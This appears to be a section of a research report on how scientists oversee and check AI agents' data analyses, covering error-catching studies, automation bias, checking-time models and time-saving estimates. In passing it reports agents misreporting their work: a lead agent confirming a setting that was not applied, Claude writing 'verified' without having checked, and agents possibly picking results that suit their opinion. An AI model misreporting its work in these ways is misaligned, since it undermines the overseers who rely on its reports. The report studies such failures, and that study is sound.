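The teams in the *PNAS* experiment searched finished work for mistakes, but a scientist who supervises agents can also catch mistakes as they happen. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) records how often one scientist did so during three experiments on films of tiny crystals at a US national laboratory. The scientist instructed a lead agent, which directed four specialist agents that ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure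 next and drew live plots. All of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

Luthra and colleagues then used a newer Claude model to trace each corrected error through the complete transcripts. The transcripts do not show who introduced some of the errors.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors caught | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors the scientist introduced | 5 | 9 | 7 |
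| Errors the lead agent introduced | 53 | 73 | 64 |
| Errors the specialist agents introduced | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Errors the scientist caught | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Specialist agents' errors the scientist caught | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |

The agents caught most of the errors in the table, including many of their own. The scientist's 12%, 12% and 26% are not detection rates, because the table leaves out errors that nobody noticed and the scientist had no chance to catch errors that an agent had already corrected. About a third or more of the corrections fixed a mistaken statement, such as a wrong diagnosis, and required no change to the code or settings.

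In the third experiment, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist saw on the live map that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, because the program was not applying the setting. The scientist also noticed that the measurements were drifting toward the wrong type of crystal packing, and that some fits reported an orientation where the data had no valid peak. Someone who knew what the sample should look like could see all of these errors in a plot, but an agent reading the settings could easily miss them.

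The scientist's own errors were mostly slips, and agents caught 19 of the 21. One was a value off by a factor of ten. Another was using the nominal distance between sample and detector. An agent used a calibration sample to show that this distance was inaccurate.

These figures cover only one scientist and depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. A person checked 21 of the correction histories and agreed with the model on 18.

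### Failures in a clinical analysis

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, examined which of an agent's failures needed an expert. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease that damages central vision. Claude wrote its own statistical plan in nine runs and was given one in nine others. Seventeen of the 18 runs produced results. A researcher compared these with the original analysis and read the code where the numbers differed.

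In seven of the nine runs where Claude used its own plan, its code wrongly excluded eyes that were exactly at a cutoff, which reduced the main group from 5,978 eyes to 5,794. The median time to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years whether or not those eyes were included, so reviewers could not have detected the error from that result. Rerunning the analysis would often have repeated the error, because Claude made it in all six runs in two of its three operating modes.

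A second error was in the formula for a model. The plan from Wu and colleagues told Claude to leave out the number of injections and explained why, but all eight completed runs included it. The model estimates a hazard ratio, which here compares how quickly patients reach good vision if they start five letters higher on an eye chart. The correct value was 1.43. Four runs gave values between 1.22 and 1.26, although one of them had other faults too. The other four came very close to 1.43, so a reviewer who looked only at those results would not have known that the formula was wrong.

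Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵). The calculation was sound, but a clinician used to the five-letter scale would have to notice the difference and convert, or the effect would look much weaker than it is.

One run split the patients' records into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows where the original analysis had 35,949. This raised a measure of the model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.87, which looks like an improvement. The run also reversed one of the findings, and Claude wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with keeping good vision for a shorter time. Comparing row counts would have exposed the first problem, and an eye specialist should have questioned the reversed finding.

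Checking the written results against the program's log would have caught few of these errors, because Claude nearly always copied the numbers correctly. Approving the plan was not enough either, because two of the best plans led to two of the worst programs, one of which crashed.

Comparison with the published study also missed a violated assumption. The main model assumes that each factor has the same relative effect throughout follow-up. The published analysis violated this assumption for several variables, and none of the 27 runs tested it. When Wu and colleagues later told Claude to run such diagnostics, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. A reviewer who knows a method's standard diagnostic can therefore get the agent to run it, but then has to judge the result.

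Wu and colleagues conclude that an expert should check the model's formula, the rules for including patients and the accuracy calculation before anyone reports results. Their researcher had the original code and results to compare with, so the study doesn't measure how many of the errors an expert would have found without the originals.

### When experts disagree about a method

Experts do not always agree on whether an analysis contains an error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyze four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent started with an opinion on the answer, tried 100 versions of the analysis and reported one.

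Forty of the reported analyses each went to three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field, who did not know that an AI had done the work. Each reviewer decided whether the analysis contained a methodological error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

The reviewers' agreement coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.30, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula is

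AC1 = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and c is the agreement the formula attributes to chance. The average reviewer passed 69% of the analyses, which makes c = 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.43. Two reviewers therefore gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree about 57% of the time, so one reviewer's verdict was almost no help in predicting another's. This calculation is rough because some reviewers may have been stricter than others.

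The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a typical publication, but not the code. They might have agreed more about whether a specific line of code departed from the plan. The summary described only the reported version and omitted the other 99, so reviewers could not tell whether the agent had picked the version that suited its opinion. Most of the reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses, including some on both sides of each question.

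If a laboratory asks one expert whether an analysis is sound, another expert may disagree with the answer. Asking for a specific error and its effect on the result is more useful, because someone else can then correct the error and rerun the analysis.

### Which check suits which error

Omitted steps are hard to find by reading, as Litvak's test of AI reviewers showed. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes an agent that, while reproducing a social-science paper, replaced a method for separating direct from indirect effects with a simple subtraction. The researchers found that two of the calculations were missing when they compared the agent's code with the original analysis.

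The table lists common errors and the check most likely to reveal each. No study has compared all these checks on the same errors. "Data" means the check exposed such an error in a real case or performed better in a test, and "reasoning" means the entry is a judgment.

| Error | Check likeliest to reveal it | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible size | Someone who knows the field looks at a plot and compares it with what they expected | Data: the scientist's catches in the experiments by Luthra and colleagues |
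| Wrong units | A rule for the allowed range, or a known-answer check | Reasoning, with one related case: the calibration sample that exposed a wrong distance |
| Coding slip | Comparison with reference code or an independent reimplementation, including row counts | Data for reference code: the 83,088 rows found by Wu and colleagues. Reasoning for a reimplementation |
| Wrong population | Someone who knows the study compares the selection code and group size with the written rule | Data where a correct count exists: the 184 missing eyes. Otherwise reasoning |
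| Unsuitable method | Several experts judge the method separately and name specific errors | Reasoning. The data from Miao and colleagues show only that one verdict is unreliable |
| Omitted step | A reviewer goes through a list of required steps and finds each one in the code | Data from a nearby setting: the online tool for reviewing medical trials. Reasoning for code |
| Claim beyond the output | Someone who knows the field reads each claim next to the result behind it | Data: two of 17 summaries in the study by Wu and colleagues had clinically important errors |

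Several of these checks work only if, before seeing the agent's result, a person has written down the expected effect size, the rule for including patients or the list of steps.

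## How trust in the AI changes how carefully people check

Reviewers also miss errors they know how to recognize, because they trust the AI and don't look closely. Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish two forms of this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In the spot-counting task, a scientist shows automation bias by accepting the agent's low count despite seeing dense clusters of spots in the images. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, such as never opening the images because the agent's earlier counts were right.

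In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than the others did. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well, however reliable the system was.

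A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also links complacency to other tasks that compete for attention. A scientist who checks an analysis while answering email will therefore probably miss more errors than a scientist who sets time aside for it.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

People find it hard to keep looking for something that is rarely there. Most of the evidence comes from a related task, searching for objects in images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security staff are also affected, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

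People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, and partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for either rare or common targets. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention.

If the same happens with data analyses, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve. The earlier example of 100 analyses assumed that the reviewer finds 60% of the errors whether the agent makes 10 or 2. If the reviewer found only 40% of the better agent's errors, 1.2 would escape instead of 0.8. That is still fewer than the 4 that escape with the older agent, but the reduction is smaller than the fivefold drop in errors made.

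### Programmers, researchers and doctors

No study seems to have tested whether scientists check an AI-run analysis less carefully when they trust the agent. The closest experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), had 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

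Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't (79%), they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

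Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Researchers' own accounts also suggest light checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 descriptions of a research task done with AI, collected in the summer of 2025. About 53% of the researchers mentioned running the code and 19% reading it, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% asking another person. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to which checks they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Most used ChatGPT rather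 than agents, and some may have run checks they didn't mention.

People can keep trusting an unreliable AI if they never learn that its answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult reasoning questions with an AI model that was either always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Scientists who accept a wrong analysis often get no such feedback.

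Medical studies show that expertise reduces overreliance on AI but does not eliminate it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

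*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. Scientists have a much stronger reason when their name will be on the analysis. But the radiologists were experts too, so a laboratory should not assume that its own staff will avoid the bias.

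A detailed record can also make people trust a result more than they should. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped 12 participants find errors faster. It did not make their verdicts meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to measure missed errors as well as review time.

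### How much checking is worth doing

Trust is a problem only if it makes people check less than they should, so it helps to know how much they should check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model that treats checking as a search for one error. If the error is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find. Each further minute is therefore less likely to reveal the error than the one before.

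A repair costs R minutes, and an escaped error costs somebody c minutes later. If a share q of analyses contain an error, checking each for V minutes costs on average

V + q[R(1 − exp(−V/κ)) + c exp(−V/κ)].

Longer checking adds to the first term but makes the large cost c less likely. The total is lowest when

V = κ ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R).

If the error rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking is not worth the time, so the best choice is not to check at all.

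Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, while an error that escapes checking wastes 600 minutes. Then q† is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 10% of the agent's analyses contain an error, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. Someone who believes the error rate is only 1% will check for less than one minute.

| Average per analysis, when 10% contain an error | Reviewer who believes 10% | Reviewer who believes 1% |
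|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Repairs | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |
| Analyses with an escaped error | 0.85% | 8.5% |

A reviewer who trusts the agent too much looks faster, but loses about 33 minutes per analysis once the time lost to missed errors is counted. A reviewer who believes every analysis is wrong checks for about 24 minutes and loses only 7 minutes compared with the best choice. When a scientist is unsure how reliable an agent is, it is therefore safer to assume too many errors than too few.

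In the model, if reviewers know the agent's true error rate and check for the best length of time, the share of analyses with an escaped error is q† whether the agent is wrong 10% or 30% of the time. A more accurate agent saves reviewers time but doesn't reduce errors in the final results until its error rate drops below q†. Making errors easier to find does reduce them. If links to the code or a few data rules cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of analyses with an escaped error falls from 0.85% to 0.42%.

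Five minutes suits a short report better than a full data analysis. Suppose an error in an analysis takes an hour to find and an hour to repair, and wastes 40 hours if it is missed. Then q†, the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time, is about 2.6%. If the true error rate is 10%, the best checking time is 82 minutes. A scientist who believes the rate is 1% will not check at all, and will lose an average of 92 minutes per analysis compared with checking for 82 minutes.

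A scientist who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below q†. In the first example, Lijo calculates that 95% confidence requires 352 audited analyses of the same kind with no errors. Few laboratories run that many similar analyses, so most cannot justify such trust from their own records.

The model assumes that each analysis has one important error, that there are no false alarms, and that the reviewer will eventually find the error. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a method is unsuitable may never find the problem, however long they look. The model also treats κ as fixed, whereas the experiments on rare targets suggest that people take longer to notice errors when they don't expect any. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how detection improves with time, the exact formulas no longer held, but too much trust never led to fewer escaped errors.

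### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine financial figures about three companies. It could look up the original figures one at a time, and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error.

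In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. At the stated time values, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses.

Across all versions of this test, the reviewer missed errors only when it did not look up a line that exposed them. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the figure. People can miss errors even when they do check. Some of the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ran tests that could not reveal the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

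The AI reviewer had been told the error rate was 3%, which made skipping the check the better choice under its instructions, so its behavior shouldn't be called automation bias either. The experiment mainly shows how much damage a false error rate can do. If a laboratory tells its AI reviewer that "this agent is rarely wrong", the reviewer may check very little.

In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the track record as unverified, but errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 briefs, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection, but warning against it did not. It is safer to leave claims about the track record out of an AI reviewer's instructions, or to require a full check whatever the stated rate.

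### Keeping reviewers alert

Telling people to be careful is the simplest remedy, but probably a weak one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that this advice treats attention as a personality trait, and cites experiments in which the effort of checking affected how many wrong AI outputs people accepted. It adds that nearly all the evidence on human oversight predates agents that work alone for long periods. Nobody seems to have tested any of the remedies below on scientists reviewing AI-run analyses, so the same caution applies to them.

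#### Planted errors

Airport security systems in many countries insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, in which the T was common, helped the students find more of the rare Ts without raising more false alarms.

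The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly one of them helped much less with finding the other. A laboratory that plants only duplicated patients could therefore make its reviewers good at spotting duplicates while they still miss a wrongly selected patient group. It would need to plant several kinds of error and remove them all before anyone uses the results.

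Other studies are less favorable to planting errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which a similar method also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better for detection than having two people read each image. But planted errors also let a laboratory estimate each reviewer's detection rate.

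#### An expectation before the result

O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when they had to work on the problem before seeing the answer, though this took more effort. These results support writing down an estimate, such as the expected number of patients, before reading the agent's result.

Forming an expectation before seeing the AI's result does not protect people who abandon it too easily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment 38 times (7%), and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. A scientist whose estimate disagrees with the agent's result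 should therefore find out why before accepting either.

#### Hiding the AI's confidence

An agent's closing message often sounds certain, and Schwartz found that Claude wrote "verified" without having checked. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such language increases automation bias, but found no study that tests this directly. Jones and colleagues provide indirect support, finding that people were much more likely to follow an AI model after a conversation with it than after reading a one-line statement of its answer.

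A reviewer could therefore look at the data, code and output first and read the agent's message last, which adds almost no work. Hiding measured error rates would be a mistake, because a reviewer needs them to decide how long to check. An agent's statement that it is 95% sure is usually not evidence of how likely an error is, unlike an error rate from audits of similar analyses.

#### Rotating reviewers

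The evidence for rotating reviewers is mostly indirect. In the flight simulator, people missed more failures after about 20 minutes with a system of constant reliability, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain attention effectively for hours. These findings support short sessions and breaks at least as much as they support rotating reviewers.

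Rotation also has a drawback, because a new reviewer has to learn the study before they can spot errors such as a wrong population or a mistaken "Nivea Men" category. A laboratory could instead keep the reviewer who knows the study and have a second person check a few accepted analyses from scratch. Becker and colleagues report mixed results on whether two searchers miss fewer rare targets, but the second person's findings would also give the first reviewer the feedback that participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed to recognize an unreliable AI.

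## How much of the time saved remains after checking

Skipping the checks makes any job look quicker. Lijo illustrates this with two analysts who use the same AI model to write the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' financial filings. The brief would take 90 minutes by hand. One analyst compares the AI's draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking the figures and finishes in 6 minutes.

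Counting only the analysts' own time, the one who checked saved 56 minutes and the one who didn't saved 84. But the unchecked brief still has two wrong figures in it. If other people lose more than 28 minutes in total because of them, the analyst who checked saved more time overall. If they lose more than 84 minutes, writing a correct brief by hand would have been quicker.

### The full account

A fair measure of the time an AI saves includes five costs:

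- instructing the AI, which includes writing the specification;
- waiting for it, unless the person can do other work meanwhile;
- checking the result;
- repairing the errors found;
- the later cost of escaped errors, whoever pays it.

An AI-assisted analysis should be compared with the same job done without AI, counting the checking, repairs and remaining errors in both. People make mistakes too, so someone should audit the finished work from both methods in the same way, without knowing which method produced it. If the audit found errors in 5% of the analyses that scientists did by hand and in 2% of those that an agent did and a scientist checked, using the agent would result in three fewer analyses with errors per hundred. Measuring only the time saved would miss this benefit.

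### A ceiling on the speedup

If a person checks every result, the checking time limits the speedup, however fast the AI is. If checking takes a fraction f of the time the job takes by hand, the speedup cannot exceed 1/f, which is 10 times when checking takes a tenth of the original time and 2 times when it takes half. Time spent instructing the AI and waiting for its results lowers the limit further.

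The ceiling depends on the person as well as the task. In the earlier example, the analysis takes 40 hours by hand and 7 to check, so the ceiling is a factor of 5.7. A specialist who could do the same analysis by hand in 10 hours, but also needs 7 to check someone else's version, can gain at most a factor of 1.4.

The best figures for this calculation come from office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested OpenAI's models and others on tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal, nursing and financial work. The 220 tasks they used for the calculation take an expert 404 minutes on average. An expert needs 109 minutes to review a model's draft, or 27% of that time. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than the expert, but with review the speedup is at most

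404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56.

The speedup would reach 3.56 only if every draft were usable. Experts rated GPT-5's work above a human professional's on 39% of tasks. If the expert reviews each draft and redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, a task takes 360 minutes on average and the speedup is 1.12. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises the speedup to 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, whose work was rated higher than the professional's on 12.5% of tasks, trying the AI first took longer than doing the work without it.

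Assuming that experts would redo every losing draft underestimates the time saved. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the losing drafts, the speedup would be about 2.2, but they would be accepting some work that was worse than a professional's.

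These figures are calculations, because nobody timed experts completing the tasks with AI. The 109 minutes is how long graders took the first time they graded a task, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to get faster with practice. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft, and it leaves out the time someone would normally spend reviewing a human's work.

The same formula shows what happens as models improve. The table keeps GPT-5's drafting time and assumes that an expert redoes every unusable draft.

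| Share of drafts that are usable | Speedup with 109 minutes of review | Speedup if review takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 6.8 |

Faster review saves little time when most AI drafts fail, because the expert spends most of the time redoing the work. Once nearly all drafts are usable, review takes up almost all of the expert's remaining time, so halving review time nearly doubles the speedup.

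Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but the share of usable drafts is probably still below 100%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None, including the two that lead the group's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees. The time saved could still be large, because a model can fall short of that standard and still produce many drafts that need only small repairs.

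### What an error has to cost

When an AI makes people both faster and more often wrong, the result depends on what an error costs. Lijo calculates a break-even cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra escaped errors per task. If an AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is

18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes.

Using the AI pays only if an escaped error costs less than ten hours.

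Lijo collected published experiments that measured both time and quality. All of them used AI models that are now old.

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A short programming task | 56% less | No clear difference |
| Professional writing | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited GPT-4 | 25% less | Scores 30–34% higher |
| A consulting task chosen to be beyond GPT-4 | 18–30% less | 14–25 percentage points more wrong answers |
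| Doctors' decisions about patients | About 2 minutes more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

The two rows on consulting come from the same project, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. For the harder task, they chose in advance a problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, was the fastest at 26.2 minutes but was right only 60.0% of the time.

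Using GPT-4 alone saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 49 minutes (6.8 minutes saved, divided by 0.139 extra errors). For GPT-4 with the overview, the limit was about 47 minutes. A client who has already acted on bad advice will usually lose more time than that.

The time saved per task can be much larger in science, so using an agent can still save time overall when each error wastes more work. Suppose an agent cuts a 40-hour analysis to 8 hours, including checking, but lets through five more errors per hundred analyses than a scientist would. Using the agent saves time overall unless each extra error wastes more than 640 hours (32/0.05), or 16 weeks of full-time work. A wrong figure in an internal report will rarely waste that much time, but an error that leads to a clinical trial easily could.

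The break-even cost shows only whether to use the AI, not how much to check its work. If one more hour of checking per analysis in this example would catch half of the five extra errors per 100 analyses, it would prevent 0.025 errors per analysis. That hour is worth spending if preventing an error saves more than 40 hours. A laboratory could be right to use the AI and still check far too little, so it also needs to estimate the best checking time.

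### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known experiment to time the same kind of work with and without AI comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

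Lijo reanalyzed the data and found that the answer depends on the type of average. The 19% describes a typical task. Measured by total hours, the programmers spent 24% more time with AI, mainly because the times with AI varied more. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

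The trial has only a rough measure of escaped errors, the time programmers spent fixing their code after another person had reviewed it. That time averaged 14.9 minutes for tasks with AI and 9.7 minutes for tasks without, a difference that could be due to chance.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown.

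The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

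Timing tasks had also become harder, because programmers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some ran several agents at once. A scientist who starts an agent, works on a grant application for an hour and then reads the output would have the same trouble saying how long the analysis took.

### Newer measurements

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) avoids several of these problems. Participants each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

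This small pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves over working by hand. It does show that a better model can still reduce the human hours a task needs, which someone who expects checking to become the limiting step might doubt. But the task suits AI unusually well because a program's speed can be measured directly, while a data analysis has no such score.

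Another approach is to measure a whole organization's output, which does not rise if staff spend the hours they save on checks and repairs. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

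The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to check.

Speeding up one step does not guarantee more finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which programmers with AI tools wrote much more code than those without, but their output of new software did not rise by as much. Time spent on review may be one reason, though deciding what to build and preparing it for users also take time.

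### Why people misjudge the time they save

In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed programmers by 19%, but they believed it had sped them up by roughly 20%. They had just done the work themselves, in projects they knew well.

One reason for such errors is that people have to imagine how long the work would have taken by hand. Another is that AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the display isn't very important to the project.

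Suppose a researcher spends 35 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, where AI makes no difference, and 5 hours on displays that would have taken 50 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 85 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working more than twice as fast. But if the displays are worth no more than 5 hours of ordinary work, the week was no more productive than 40 hours of ordinary work.

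Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics or PhD students, about how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Those figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, and METR concluded that the two whose public output it could inspect had both overstated their gains.

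METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have estimated more cautiously because they knew about the earlier trial, or their work may have suited AI less well. Most participants came from online directories and METR's contacts, and only about 2% of those emailed replied, so the survey does not represent technical workers in general.

Errors missed in checking also distort people's own estimates of the time they saved. The analyst who finished the brief in 6 minutes would honestly report saving 84 minutes, because someone else will discover the wrong figures later. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues could not count errors they had not yet found.

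### What scientific studies have recorded

No study of an AI-run analysis seems to have measured the net time saved, after subtracting the time experts spent. In the particle-physics study by Gao and colleagues, published in November 2026, a physicist set the agents' goals, approved changes and large computing jobs, and interpreted the results. The team didn't record the physicist's active time in a form suitable for measuring productivity, so it makes no claim about a speedup.

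Gao and colleagues propose that future studies record human time, total elapsed time, computing costs and the number of validated tasks completed per researcher-hour. The last measure is better than the number of analyses produced because it includes only results that have passed their checks. It still includes results with errors that the checks missed, so a laboratory would also need to audit a sample of the validated results.

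The companies' studies of how scientists use AI do not show how much of the time saved remains after checking. The study by Liao and colleagues did not time any checking, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with Claude but uses scenarios to discuss faster research.

Schwartz, Innocenti, and Yan and Zhang reported how many hours people spent on their projects, but in each case the time the work would have taken without AI is an estimate.

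Errors as large as those in METR's trial would not erase the large reported savings. The programmers in that trial thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. If Schwartz overestimated the savings in expert hours by the same factor, the lowest estimate would fall from a factor of about 4 to just under 3. However, people may misjudge a months-long project more badly than a short programming task.

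The 2024 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues comes closest to a full account in science, because it timed randomly assigned teams and counted the errors they found. The teams that could use ChatGPT were no faster than those without it and found fewer major errors. But these teams used very old models and were checking other people's analyses rather than producing new ones.

A small trial in science could test the largest claimed time savings. Lijo calculates that an experiment the size of METR's first trial can reliably detect a difference of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,350 tasks. By the same reasoning, about 26 analyses would be enough to detect a twofold difference, if their times vary no more than those of the programmers in METR's trial and many different scientists take part.

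### Which tasks keep the saving

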